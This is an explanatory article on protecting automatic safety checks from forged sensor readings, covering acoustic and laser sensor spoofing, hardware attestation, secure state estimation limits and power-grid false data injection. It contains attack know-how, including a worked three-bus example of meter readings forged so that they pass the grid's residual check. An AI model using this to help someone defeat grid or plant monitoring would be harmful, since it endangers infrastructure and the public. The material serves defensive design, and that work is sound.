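# Independent Physical Sensing and Hardware Attestation as Safeguards Against Forged Sensor Readings

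## Sensors, forged readings and what an anchor is

An automatic safety check compares a measurement with a limit and acts when the measurement crosses it. For example, a reactor shuts down when its fuel gets too hot, and a car brakes when its radar detects an obstacle. The check relies on the reading being accurate, so someone can defeat it by forging the reading, without tampering with the check itself. Engineers have two main remedies. They can measure the same quantity, or one closely tied to it, through a different physical effect that the forger cannot manipulate. Or they can build the sensor around protected hardware that attaches a cryptographic proof of origin to each reading, which is called attestation.

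### The path of a reading

The University of Texas at Austin's *Updated Safety Analysis Report in Support of the License Renewal Application* (2023) describes a small TRIGA research reactor in enough detail to trace one reading through the system. If either of two instruments shows a fuel temperature above a preset level, the control rods drop into the core and the chain reaction stops. The *Proposed Revision of affected Technical Specifications*, on file with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, limits that level to 600°C for another TRIGA reactor.

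TRIGA reactors measure fuel temperature with thermocouples inside a few of their fuel elements. A thermocouple is a junction of two metals that produces a small voltage when hot, about 25 millivolts at 600°C for a common type. It is the transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into an electrical one. A transmitter converts the voltage into a current that rises with temperature, and the current runs to a cabinet in the reactor bay, where an analog-to-digital converter turns it into a number. A 12-bit converter, for instance, would divide the range from 0 to 600°C into 4,096 steps of about 0.15 degrees and pass on only the step number. Firmware, the software built into such equipment, converts that number back into degrees, and a data link carries the result to the control room computer.

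No stage on this path can check its input against the fuel itself. In December 2023, a failed amplifier at the Missouri University of Science and Technology's research reactor produced a high-power shutdown signal while the true power stayed normal, according to an event list kept by TRTR, an association of research reactors. By chance, the error was in the safe direction. Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), call the arrangement a "chain of blind trust", in which each component treats its input as valid and passes on the result.

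Larger systems add an estimator before the check, while the Texas reactor uses a much simpler setup. An estimator is an algorithm that combines many readings into a best guess of the true state, such as an aircraft's position and speed. It also predicts each sensor's reading, and the difference between the predicted and received readings, called the residual, can trigger an alarm.

The reactor also has a second, shorter shutdown route. The temperature transmitter contains a comparator, a simple circuit that switches a contact when the signal passes a preset level, cutting the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods. This wiring is independent of the digital control system, so the reactor can shut down without waiting for the converter, firmware, data link or computer.

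### Three places to forge it

A forger can tamper with the channel that carries the reading, the device that produces it, or the physical stimulus that the device senses.

The forger can insert false messages into the channel, change real ones or hold them back. A subtler method is replay, which presents genuine readings from another time or place as current ones. A recording of a calm afternoon can pass plausibility checks because its readings were correct when they were taken. The Texas reactor has watchdog timers that shut it down if either of its two computers stops responding, and it also shuts down if the computers lose communication with each other. These measures catch a dead link but would not catch one that delivered false numbers on time and in the right format.

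A forger who targets the device can alter its firmware or replace it with an imitation. *Combating Software and Sybil Attacks to Data Integrity in Crowd-Sourced Embedded Systems* (Dua, Bulusu and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a traffic service that collects locations from drivers' phones. Someone who wants a quiet street could simulate many phones on one powerful computer and have them report positions that make the street look jammed. The channel carrying these reports may still work correctly.

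The physical stimulus is harder to deal with. Yan and colleagues mention a hairdryer pointed at a thermocouple, which then correctly reports the temperature of the air around its junction, but not that of the room. They exclude this kind of manipulation from their study because redesigning the sensor would not prevent it. They study transduction attacks, in which a physical signal exploits the sensor's own physics to make its output wrong even about its immediate surroundings. Both count as spoofing because the sensor processes a false signal as if it were real. In one demonstration, electromagnetic waves aimed at a thermocouple made the connected software display −1,409°F (about −801°C), which is far below absolute zero. Software could easily reject that reading as physically impossible, but it could not reject a false reading of 400°C on the same grounds.

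### Sound that moves an accelerometer, light that speaks

The best-known measurements concern the accelerometers in phones and fitness trackers. Such a chip contains a microscopic mass on springs, which shifts when the chip accelerates. The mass has a resonant frequency, and sound near that frequency shakes it even when the phone is lying still. The shaking is far too fast to pass for ordinary movement, but sampling can make it look slow. A converter that samples 1,000 times a second records a 1,001-hertz vibration as a 1-hertz swing, an effect called aliasing. A filter before the converter should remove the vibration, but it may let some through.

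Accelerometers detect motion through the movement of a small mass, but sound can move that mass too. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They used sound to push the output of 75 percent of the models off its true value, and they could control the output of 65 percent. When they played a video with added tones on a Samsung Galaxy S5, the phone's accelerometer produced a signal that spelled "WALNUT", as Electronics360's *MEMS Accelerometers May Be Vulnerable To Sound Wave Attacks* (2017) reported. The sound came from the phone's own loudspeaker, and the phone needed no tampering. The researchers also added steps to a Fitbit's count.

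A later survey with the same short title, *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), classifies results of this kind under one scheme. Every sensor has an intended mapping, such as from audible sound to a recording, and unintended "out-of-band" mappings of two kinds. An out-of-range weakness involves the right kind of signal at the wrong strength or frequency. For example, a microphone responds to ultrasound, and slight distortion in its amplifier turns the ultrasound into an audible command. A cross-field weakness involves the wrong kind of signal. Laser light of varying brightness, for instance, can warm parts of a microphone, causing movement that the microphone registers as speech. The survey presents the possible conversions between forms of energy in a seven-by-seven table. A sensor is open to injection if some path through the table leads from a signal the attacker can send to an electrical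 one.

The longest attack ranges that the survey reports are about 20 metres for ultrasound against microphones, 7.7 metres for sound against motion sensors and other non-acoustic sensors, and 25 metres for lasers against microphones. Radio interference mostly works at close range and tends to need bulky, expensive equipment. These are laboratory results, and according to some studies that the survey cites, they may not fully carry over to the field. How much these limits protect a sensor depends on the site. To get within eight metres of a sensor in a guarded plant, an attacker would have to be well inside the fence, but anyone can approach a camera beside a public road, and an adversary has direct access to an instrument in its own building.

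Better filters and shielding help, but Xiao and colleagues think it is impractical to eliminate every such weakness through design. Buyers seldom learn of these weaknesses because manufacturers mainly test how accurately a sensor measures its intended signals. The surrounding system gives partial protection at best. Feedback control makes a drone immune to most false oscillations faster than about 5 hertz, but if a false tilt reading persists, the same feedback will steer the drone to correct a tilt that does not exist.

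### What makes a reading an anchor

An anchor is a reading or proof that a safety check may trust because the assumed adversary cannot forge it. A reading that this adversary can forge is called an ordinary reading. Because the same reading may be forgeable by one adversary and not by another, the definition can be applied only after specifying what the adversary can touch, which keys they hold and how close they can get.

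If an intruder has full control of the software on the Texas reactor's two computers, but of nothing else, the temperature on the operator's screen is an ordinary reading. The comparator's contact is an anchor against this intruder, because the comparator acts on the current before any software handles it. If the adversary is instead a dishonest technician who can open the transmitter and change the preset level, the contact is an ordinary reading too, even though the equipment is the same. "Hard-wired" and "tamper-proof" describe equipment, and a designer still has to work out which adversaries that equipment stops.

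Anchors matter because better software cannot replace them once the adversary controls most of the readings. This limit has a short mathematical proof. There are two kinds of anchor.

The first kind is an independent modality, which senses a different physical effect, so that forging one reading does not forge the other. Besides its thermocouples, the Texas reactor has ionization chambers and a fission chamber, which respond to neutrons. Heating a thermocouple does not affect these chambers, so a forger who wanted to hide a runaway reaction would have to forge both readings, by different means and in a consistent way. The chambers measure power rather than temperature. Because power heats the fuel, each reading limits what the other can plausibly be, but only as tightly as the known relation between them allows. Most independent modalities leave some range in which a forged reading would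 still be plausible.

Independence is also hard to establish, because sensors can share a weakness. Two thermocouples of the same make guard against one of them breaking, but not against a cause that upsets both. Xiao and colleagues note, for example, that interference injected through a power cable can reach every redundant sensor on that supply. Nuclear regulators have worried about accidental failures of this kind for decades. In early 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for failures with a common cause, according to a guide from its successor, the NRC. The criteria for protection systems quoted in another NRC guide require designers to use diversity of function, or of component design and "principles of operation", to the extent practical. The University of Texas at Austin notes that a more lenient standard, written for research reactors,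 accepts simple redundancy, meaning separate instruments for the same quantity. That may well be enough against chance failures, but an adversary will look for a common cause, and may start with a weakness that would turn up by accident only once in a thousand years.

### Attestation

The second kind of anchor uses cryptography. Its simplest building block is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. Hash functions are designed to make it infeasible to find two different inputs that produce the same string. Comparing a file's current hash with an earlier one therefore shows whether the file has changed, provided the earlier hash is genuine.

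A message authentication code uses a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. The sender computes a tag from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the computation to check it. Nobody can produce a valid tag without the key, but the receiver has the key and could forge messages in the sender's name, so the method is a poor fit for parties who distrust each other. A digital signature avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can use the public key to verify the signature but not to create one. Neither method stops replay, because the tag or signature on an old reading remains valid. The usual remedy is to include in each message a counter, a time or a random number that the receiver has just chosen.

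Security then depends on where the private key is stored. The component that stores it, and on which the rest of the system depends, is the root of trust. In many computers it is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (Liu, Saroiu and colleagues) describes how such a chip gets its identity: the manufacturer places a unique key pair inside it and signs a certificate that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone who relies on the chip therefore also relies on the manufacturer to have built it correctly and kept its own signing key secret.

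A key that signs for whatever software happens to be running would prove little. Measured boot deals with this. As the device starts, each program is hashed before it runs, and the chip folds the hash into a register R by the rule

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(program)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a chosen value, so an altered program leaves a mark that no later program can erase. In remote attestation, a distant verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns the register and that number under its signature. The verifier compares the register with the value that approved software would give. A match shows which software started. It does not show that the software is free of flaws, and an intruder who exploits a flaw after start-up may leave the register as it was.

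A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the ordinary operating system, to reduce the amount of code that must be vouched for. Liu and colleagues put the software for a satellite-positioning receiver inside one, Arm's TrustZone, so that malware elsewhere on the device could not alter a position unnoticed. One key signs both the position and the record of the software that produced it. Signing readings in hardware can use little power. Dua and colleagues built a temperature sensor around a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that signed and sent a sample every 30 seconds, with a projected battery life of more than 80 days. They assumed that the chip would keep its key secret, although by their account an attacker had extracted a key from an obsolete TPM in about six months with equipment worth about $200,000.

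### A valid signature on a false reading

These mechanisms protect the device and the channel, but only once a reading exists, so they cannot stop a forger who manipulates the stimulus. Liu and colleagues give the example of a lighter held beside a temperature sensor, which produces a falsely high reading, and place this outside the scope of their system. The secure processor signs the false reading, the software record matches, and every verification succeeds. The same happens in a transduction attack. A signature identifies who reported a reading but does not establish that the reading is true. *Veracity, Plausibility, and Reputation*, a paper on the security of such systems, states that "false data will be delivered securely" and proposes veracity as a separate security property, which the usual protections for data in transit do not provide.

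Attestation can sometimes cover how a reading was produced. Some positioning receivers have a test mode that reports a simulated location, and a signature on the output alone would be as valid for that location as for a real one. Liu and colleagues therefore require the signature to cover the sensor's settings as well as its output. The settings would not show that someone had held a lighter to a temperature sensor.

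Dua and colleagues accept the gap and argue that it is tolerable because people will tamper with the physical world far less often than with software. That seems right for their application, since simulating a thousand phones costs almost nothing, but driving a thousand real cars slowly down a street takes a thousand drivers. The argument is much weaker where one instrument guards one valuable thing, because a forger could then succeed just by holding a lighter to the sensor.

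## Why a better estimator cannot defeat an adversary who controls most readings

Five thermometers hang in the same room. Two read 20°C, three read 80°C, and an adversary may have forged up to three of the readings. The room could be at 20°C with the three high readings forged, or at 80°C with the two low readings forged. An estimator receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them.

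Answering 50°C gives an error of 30 degrees in each world, and any other answer gives a larger error in one of them. Choosing randomly between 20 and 80 does not help, because at any odds the estimator will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. The adversary also chooses the size of the gap, so it could be 600 degrees instead of 60. None of this depends on how the estimator works, so it holds for both a simple average and a neural network.

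If the adversary could forge at most two thermometers, a majority vote would be right, because a true temperature of 20°C would require three forged readings. In *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors*, Ren, Mo and colleagues (2019) found that for noisy sensors of identical quality, a refined form of majority vote called the trimmed mean does best as readings accumulate. If q sensors may be false, the estimator discards the q highest and q lowest values and averages the rest. With five thermometers and q = 2, only the middle reading of 80°C remains, and with q = 3, there is nothing left to average. Ren and colleagues point out that older work on robust statistics assumed that bad readings are independent of each other. A forger can violate that assumption by making three thermometers agree.

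In *Secure Estimation in the Presence of Integrity Attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli (2015) looked for the estimator that minimizes the worst-case expected error for a single quantity. When the adversary can forge half the readings or more, that estimator ignores every reading and reports the value the designer expected beforehand. If the designer expected 21°C, it reports 21°C whatever the thermometers show.

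### Watching the system over time

A real installation gives an estimator more to work with than five copies of one number. Its sensors measure different quantities, and known laws govern how those quantities change, so a forger has to keep the false story consistent from one moment to the next. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out exactly how much this helps. They describe the system with two equations, which in slightly changed notation are

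x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + a(t).

Here x(t) is the state at time t, a list of n numbers such as temperatures and pressures. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next. The matrix C gives the readings a state should produce on the p sensors, and y(t) is the list of readings the estimator receives. Each entry of the attack a(t) is zero for an untouched sensor and can be any number for an attacked one. The adversary controls at most q sensors, always the same ones, and the estimator does not know which. The model has no noise, which favours the defender.

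A sensor distinguishes two starting states if they would give different readings on it at some point during the T steps of observation. In symbols, if the states differ by d, the sensor's entry is nonzero in at least one of Cd, CAd, ..., CA^(T−1)d. The theorem is that an estimator can recover the state despite any attack on q sensors if and only if every pair of different starting states is distinguished by more than 2q sensors. There are only p sensors, so recovery requires q to be less than p/2.

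To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that some nonzero state d affects the readings of at most 2q sensors. Split those sensors into two groups, F and G, with at most q in each. In the first case, the system starts in state d, and the adversary controls G and sets its readings to zero. In the second, the system starts in state zero, and the adversary controls F and sets its readings to what d would have produced. In both cases, F reports the readings of d, and all the other sensors report zero. Any estimator therefore receives the same readings in both cases and must get the starting state wrong in at least one of them.

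The condition is also sufficient. Suppose that two different states could each explain the same readings with at most q attacked sensors. Subtracting one explanation from the other cancels the readings, so the difference d between the states shows only in sensors attacked under at least one of the explanations, at most 2q in all. If every difference shows in more than 2q sensors, only one state can fit. The estimator can find it by searching for the state that requires the fewest forged sensors. For the five thermometers in a room of constant temperature, every difference shows in all five, so the condition becomes 5 > 2q, which allows up to two forgeries.

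*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) introduced the term "sparse observability" for this property. A system is s-sparse observable if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any s of them are removed. To recover the state when q sensors are forged, the system must be 2q-sparse observable. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) gives the same reason for the limit of one half, which is that beyond it several states can map to the same measurements.

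Fawzi and colleagues show that after n time steps, further readings cannot increase the number of attacked sensors that an estimator can correct for. Better computing can help, but only up to that number. Finding the smallest set of attacked sensors is computationally very hard in general, so they replaced the problem with an easier one that usually has the same answer. On a randomly generated system with 20 sensors, this method recovered the state in every trial with up to five attacked sensors, while the theoretical maximum for nearly all such systems is nine. Better software could close that gap, but with ten attacked sensors the readings no longer determine the state.

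One half is also only an upper limit. All choices of A and C reach it except a set of measure zero, but engineered systems are often among the exceptions. Fawzi and colleagues tested their method on a model of a power grid with 35 sensors, for which the limit would be 17. Thirty-four of the sensors measured power, which depends only on differences between the angles of the generators' rotors. If all the angles shift by the same amount, only the remaining sensor, which measures one rotor's angle directly, registers the change. By the theorem, the grid's state therefore cannot be recovered if an adversary can forge that one sensor. In their simulations, the researchers excluded that sensor from attack and picked the attacked sensors at random, which a real adversary would not do. Under these conditions, the method recovered the state in every trial with up to four attacked sensors and in more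 than 90 percent of trials with up to twelve.

In his lecture slides *Secure CPS*, Tabuada (2019) defends the assumption that the adversary always controls the same sensors by arguing that taking over another sensor takes time, during which the set stays fixed. He adds that the results hold whether the adversary attacks the sensor or its communication link. Ren and colleagues note that if the set could change at every step, the errors of all such estimators could grow without limit.

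The theorem also applies to a controller that steers the system without estimating its state. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if any control law brings the system to rest quickly enough despite attacks on any q sensors, an estimator could also have recovered the state. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the theorem to an adversary who also forges commands to motors and valves. The limit of one half still applies to sensors, but there is no such general limit for commands. In some systems, the estimator can recover the state even if the adversary forges every command.

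### Detecting a forgery without locating it

An estimator that cannot recover the true state may still detect that something is wrong. If four of the five thermometers read 80°C and the fifth reads 20°C, the readings clearly conflict. To avoid detection, the adversary must make all the readings fit one false state, which is possible only if the true and false states produce the same readings at every untouched sensor. An estimator can therefore detect every harmful attack on q sensors if any two states produce different readings at more than q sensors. Correcting the attack requires different readings at more than 2q sensors. With five thermometers, the estimator can detect up to four forgeries but correct at most two.

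Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues relate this to error-correcting codes in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015). If any two valid messages differ in at least q + 1 places, a receiver can detect up to q errors, because q errors cannot turn one valid message into another. Correcting them requires valid messages to differ in at least 2q + 1 places, so that the damaged message stays closer to the original than to any other valid message.

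Detection alone lets an adversary who holds a single thermometer raise the alarm at any time, a problem the theorem does not cover. If four forgeries are possible, the operators cannot tell from the readings whether one thermometer is false or the other four are. If the alarm shuts the system down automatically, the adversary can trigger a shutdown at will. A research reactor can tolerate this, since dropping the control rods loses some working time and leaves the reactor safe, but an aircraft in flight has no comparably safe state. Repeated false alarms might also lead the staff to raise the threshold, which could be what the adversary wanted.

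Noise makes detection harder still, because genuine sensors then disagree too. Mishra and colleagues consider three noisy sensors, one of which the adversary controls. Their method applies a Kalman filter, a standard estimator for noisy systems, to each pair's readings over time and looks for a pair whose readings stay consistent with its own estimate over a long window. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. An adversary can make the attacked sensors report zero, so even an estimator given a list of the attacked sensors could use only the others. In the worst case those are the least informative sensors, and over a long enough window the method is as accurate as that case allows.

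### Forged readings that satisfy the grid's equations

In a power grid, a forger can defeat detection with a small share of the meters. Control centres collect readings of the power on each line and at each bus, which is a junction where lines, generators and customers connect. From these they estimate the voltage angle at each bus, meaning how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind that of a reference bus. In a common simplified model, the power on a line is the difference between the angles at its two ends divided by the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. The m readings then depend on the n unknown angles through

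z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x the list of angles, H a known matrix and e the meters' random errors. The estimator computes the angles x̂ that fit the readings best, giving more weight to more accurate meters. The residual is z − Hx̂, and an alarm sounds if its length exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers choose τ from the chi-square distribution, which describes the sum of squared random errors, so that genuine readings trigger the alarm at some acceptable rate.

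Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, pointed out a gap in this test. Suppose that an adversary adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any list of false changes to the angles. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The forged readings are what a real grid would have produced in a different state. The residual is therefore exactly the same as before the attack, and no threshold will catch it.

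For example, let a grid have three buses and a reactance of 1 on each line, with bus 1 as the reference, so the unknowns are the angles at buses 2 and 3. Three meters measure the power from bus 1 to bus 2, from bus 1 to bus 3, and from bus 2 to bus 3. The rows of H are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). Suppose the true angles are −0.2 and −0.3 and one unit of power is 100 megawatts (MW). An adversary who chooses c = (0.1, 0) needs to change the readings by a = (−0.1, 0, 0.1), which involves only meters 1 and 3.

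| Meter | Line | True flow | Reported flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bus 1 to bus 2 | 20 MW | 10 MW |
| 2 | bus 1 to bus 3 | 30 MW | 30 MW |
| 3 | bus 2 to bus 3 | 10 MW | 20 MW |

With equal reactances, genuine readings must satisfy meter 1 + meter 3 = meter 2. Both the true flows (20 + 10 = 30) and the forged ones (10 + 20 = 30) satisfy this equation. The operators see half the real load on the first line, and they see bus 2 supplying 10 MW to the grid when it is drawing 10 MW. A fourth meter at that bus would contradict the others, unless the adversary forged it too.

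An adversary who controlled only one meter could hide only much smaller errors. If each meter has a typical random error of 1 MW and the operators accept a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the alarm sounds when the three readings depart from that balance by more than about 3.4 MW. A single check would therefore miss a lone forgery of 3.4 MW about half the time, but would almost always detect one of 10 MW. An adversary who forges two meters in coordination can add an error of any size without making an alarm more likely.

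In simulations on standard test grids, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that the adversary's task gets no harder as the grid grows. On the largest grid, with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, controlling ten meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into a chosen angle. If any undetected error would do, four meters at the grid's weakest point were enough. If the meters were picked at random, the adversary needed about 40 percent of them to be almost sure of finding an undetectable attack. The adversary must know H and be able to alter the readings before the estimator receives them. Utilities usually keep the configuration secret, but the researchers noted that a commercial mapping system already covered the power plants, major substations and high-voltage lines of North America.

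### Which meters to protect

In the three-bus grid, protecting meters 1 and 2 blocks every attack of this kind. If the adversary cannot change meter 1, the first entry of a must be zero, so the first entry of c is zero. The same argument for meter 2 makes the second entry of c zero, so no false change remains. Protecting meter 1 alone is not enough, because the adversary could still shift the angle at bus 3 by forging meters 2 and 3.

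In general, an undetectable attack exists exactly when some nonzero c satisfies H_P c = 0, where H_P consists of the rows of H that belong to protected meters. To rule this out, the protected meters must determine all n angles by themselves, which takes at least n meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter reached the same number by showing that an adversary who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always carry out an undetectable attack, so at least n must stay out of reach. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, a 2010 paper by Bobba and colleagues, concludes that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient. A basic set is a smallest set of meters that determines every angle, so it contains n meters.

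The n protected meters also have to be the right ones. If the first line of the three-bus grid had two meters, protecting only those two would leave the angle at bus 3 open to forgery. The 300-bus grid needs at least 299 of its 1,122 meters protected, or about 27 percent, while an adversary needs only four at the weakest point. Full protection therefore amounts to a second measuring system that could estimate the grid's state alone, and the other meters serve mainly to reduce noise.

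Bobba and colleagues also consider verifying some of the state variables independently. Phasor measurement units are well suited to this because they measure voltage angles directly, but they get their time from satellite signals, which a forger may be able to spoof.

### What trusted sensors change

Bobba's condition covers an adversary who may control every unprotected meter, and the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues covers one who may control any q sensors. Together they give a rule for the usual case, in which some sensors are anchors and the adversary can forge up to q of the others.

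The state remains ambiguous exactly when some nonzero difference d between two states shows in no anchor and in at most 2q ordinary sensors. If two different states explain the same readings, their difference can show only in sensors that the adversary forged in one world or the other. There are at most 2q of these, and none is an anchor. Conversely, if such a d exists, the adversary can split the sensors where it shows into two groups and build the two worlds as before.

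If the anchors alone determine the state, every difference shows in at least one of them, and q no longer matters. For example, a sixth thermometer that the adversary cannot forge gives the room's temperature even if the other five are false. Anchors that determine only part of the state can also help a lot. In the 35-sensor grid, the one troublesome difference was the equal shift of all the angles, and making the rotor-angle sensor an anchor removes that problem. If the budget covers only one anchor, the best place for it is where it will show the difference that the fewest ordinary sensors show.

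An anchor in the wrong place helps little. If only meter 1 is protected in the three-bus grid, a change in the angle at bus 3 affects two unprotected meters but not the anchor. If the adversary forges one of those two readings, the estimator can detect the conflict but cannot tell which reading is false. A single forgery was already detectable but not correctable in the unprotected grid, so the anchor brings no improvement in this respect.

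Relying on an anchor also concentrates the risk. If five thermometers count equally, an adversary has to forge three to outvote the rest. If the check instead follows a sixth thermometer, the anchor, whatever the others read, and the designer was wrong to think it unforgeable, forging that one is enough. A sensible design therefore still compares the anchor with the ordinary thermometers and treats persistent disagreement as a reason to inspect both.

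### How precise the anchor must be

The trusted-sensor condition assumes perfect readings, but real anchors have random errors, so a small forgery can go undetected. In the three-bus grid with meters 1 and 2 protected, the adversary can still forge meter 3. With the same random error of 1 MW per meter and the same false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a forgery of 3.4 MW passes about half the time. The estimator spreads the discrepancy over all three meters, so the forgery shifts the estimated flow by about 1.1 MW on each protected line and about 2.3 MW on the third. Without protection, the error could have been 10 MW or any other amount.

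The alarm threshold matters as much as the anchor's quality. Suppose that an anchor thermometer has a typical random error of 1°C and that, once a minute, a computer compares it with an estimate based on ordinary readings. If the errors follow the usual bell curve and are independent from minute to minute, the choice looks like this:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Forgery that one check catches 98 percent of the time |
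|---|---|---|
| 3°C | about four a day | 5°C |
| 4°C | about one every 11 days | 6°C |
| 5°C | about one every three years | 7°C |

If each false alarm stopped a plant, four a day would probably be intolerable, but one every three years might be acceptable, even though a forger could then hide two more degrees. The designer can allow for the hidden degrees by setting the check to act below the safety limit. If the fuel must never exceed 600°C and a forger could hide 7 degrees, the check can act at 593°C.

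Averaging reduces the error a forger can hide, because the mean of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the random error of one. Relative to that error, a threshold of 0.5°C on the mean is as strict as one of 5°C on a single reading. But collecting 100 readings takes 100 minutes, and a sudden forgery could do its damage sooner. Averaging also does not reduce calibration error, so if the anchor might read half a degree low, a forger can hide an error of about half a degree indefinitely.

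### Physical limits, prior knowledge and learned models

The two worlds in the thermometer example explain the readings equally well only if we ignore the fact that bedrooms do not reach 80°C. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge the general point that fewer pairs of worlds can explain the same readings if some states are impossible or the adversary can add only a limited disturbance, but they do not pursue it.

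Limits on the state rule out impossible values, but an adversary can still forge any state that could really occur, including the rare ones that a safety check exists to catch. Limits on the rate of change also help. If the room cannot warm or cool by more than 1°C a minute, a sudden jump to 80°C is an obvious forgery. But an adversary who raises the readings by half a degree a minute passes the rate test every time and reaches 80°C in two hours. Rate limits slow the forgery but do not cap its final size unless a trusted reading arrives now and then. One accurate anchor reading an hour would keep this drift below 30 degrees, and one every ten minutes would keep it below 5. Conservation laws cannot replace these trusted readings either, since the forged flows in the three-bus grid balance perfectly. An adversary may not even need to compute consistent readings, because a replay of old plant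 readings is already consistent.

Prior knowledge of what is likely runs into a related difficulty. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two worlds after seeing the readings are

odds before × (probability of the readings at 20°C ÷ probability of the readings at 80°C).

An adversary who produces the same readings in both worlds makes the second factor equal to 1, so the readings do not change the odds. This is the intuition behind Mo and Sinopoli's result that the best worst-case estimator falls back on its prior guess. If a plant overheats on one day in 10,000, such an estimator will report normal conditions on that day too. It would almost always be right, but it would miss the overheating that the operators installed it to detect.

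A model trained on years of data makes the same objection stronger. It might have learned that the room's temperature tracks its heater's electricity use, and reject 80°C because the heater was off. That inference could well be right, but it depends on the electricity reading. If the adversary cannot forge that reading, it is an anchor, and the designer should list and protect it as one. Otherwise, the adversary can forge it along with the rest. The model is also a trusted input. Someone has to make sure that its training data were genuine, that nobody has altered the model since, and that the plant still behaves as it did during training. The grid estimator relies on its matrix H in the same way. Learned models can make forgery more laborious, which may be enough against a careless adversary, but their extra power comes from information that somebody has to protect from the adversary.

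### A 2025 claim to pass the halfway limit

Wei Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that the older theorems are too conservative and that an estimator can recover the exact state even when more than half the sensors are false. The first step of the method is sound. For each possible set of attacked sensors, it computes the state from the other sensors. One of these sets is the real one, so the true state must be among the results, provided that the remaining sensors always determine it. But Liu concedes that this does not show which of the results is the true state.

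To identify the true state, the method computes a candidate from each combination of sensors that leaves out one more sensor than the adversary can attack. Several of these combinations contain only untouched sensors and all give the true state, so the method looks for a value that repeats. In an example where the adversary attacks four of six sensors, the true state appears twice among six candidates and the other four all differ. The method succeeds there because the false readings are unrelated to one another.

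When three of the five thermometers are forged, the same method computes one candidate from each thermometer: 20, 20, 80, 80 and 80. The true value must appear at least twice, but 20 and 80 both do, so the method cannot tell which is true. Liu states the conditions under which an adversary can create such a false match and judges them very hard to meet, because the adversary must know the system's equations and coordinate the forgeries. That is true of some adversaries, but it is a weak basis for a safety check. Ren and colleagues take the opposite view, citing the principle in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

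Liu also shows that the method is guaranteed to succeed, whatever the adversary does, if the candidates computed only from untouched sensors outnumber all the others. This cannot happen when half the sensors or more are false, because the false sensors can then form at least as many combinations of any given size as the untouched ones. The guarantee therefore stops at the limit that the earlier theorems set. When more than half are false, the method works only against adversaries who fail to coordinate.

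### Using a little verified data

A list of candidates can still be very useful when something trustworthy is available to choose among them. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) develops a theory around this idea. It considers a large dataset in which only a fraction α is genuine, possibly far below one half, and the rest may be anything. When α is one half, the false data can be an exact copy of the genuine data, shifted by some large amount, and no method can tell which is which. The paper therefore sets a weaker goal, called list-decodable learning, which is to produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate.

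A short list can suffice because false data that resemble the genuine data shift the answer only a little, while false data that differ greatly form a separate cluster, whose answer the method can add to the list. If one tenth of the data is genuine, the dataset can hold only about ten clusters as large as the genuine one.

Verified data can then be used to choose among the candidates on the list. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified points required to grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among a thousand takes only about twice as many points as choosing among thirty. Conversely, if a problem is solvable from k verified points, one can produce a list by drawing random groups of k from the untrusted data until one group is likely to be entirely genuine. This takes about (1/α)^k draws, where α is the genuine fraction of the data. For α = 0.1 and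 k = 3, that is about a thousand groups, each supplying one candidate. These methods require some of the untrusted data to be genuine, because if the adversary can forge every reading, the list may not contain the true answer.

A weakness of the early methods was that even the best candidate could be fairly inaccurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list buys accuracy. They treat the case in which the genuine data are independent points scattered in a bell-shaped cloud of known spread around an unknown centre, in any number of dimensions. To get within a distance ε of the centre, the list needs about

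L = exp(constant × log²(1/α) / ε²)

candidates, and they prove that no method can do with substantially fewer. About log L / ε² trusted points then suffice to choose among them.

Substituting L into that expression gives log²(1/α) / ε⁴ trusted points, up to a constant. This number does not depend on the number of dimensions, whereas the number needed to locate the centre from trusted points alone grows in proportion to it. The untrusted data are therefore valuable when the unknown has very many components. However, halving the error multiplies the number of trusted points required by sixteen, compared with four when using trusted points alone. A plant's sensors are also seldom independent samples of one distribution, so the formula cannot be applied directly to a control room.

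The simpler lesson about choosing from a list still applies, and it means that cheap anchors can be useful. In the thermometer example, the list is 20°C and 80°C. An anchor with a typical error of 10 degrees, far too crude to control a heater, would pick the wrong value only about once in 700 attempts. The final answer would be as precise as the ordinary thermometers, not the anchor. The adversary's best response is to forge readings closer to the true temperature. If the false readings were 25°C instead of 80°C, the same anchor would choose wrongly about 40 percent of the time, but the error would be only 5 degrees.

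## Ship tracking: self-reported positions checked by satellite radar

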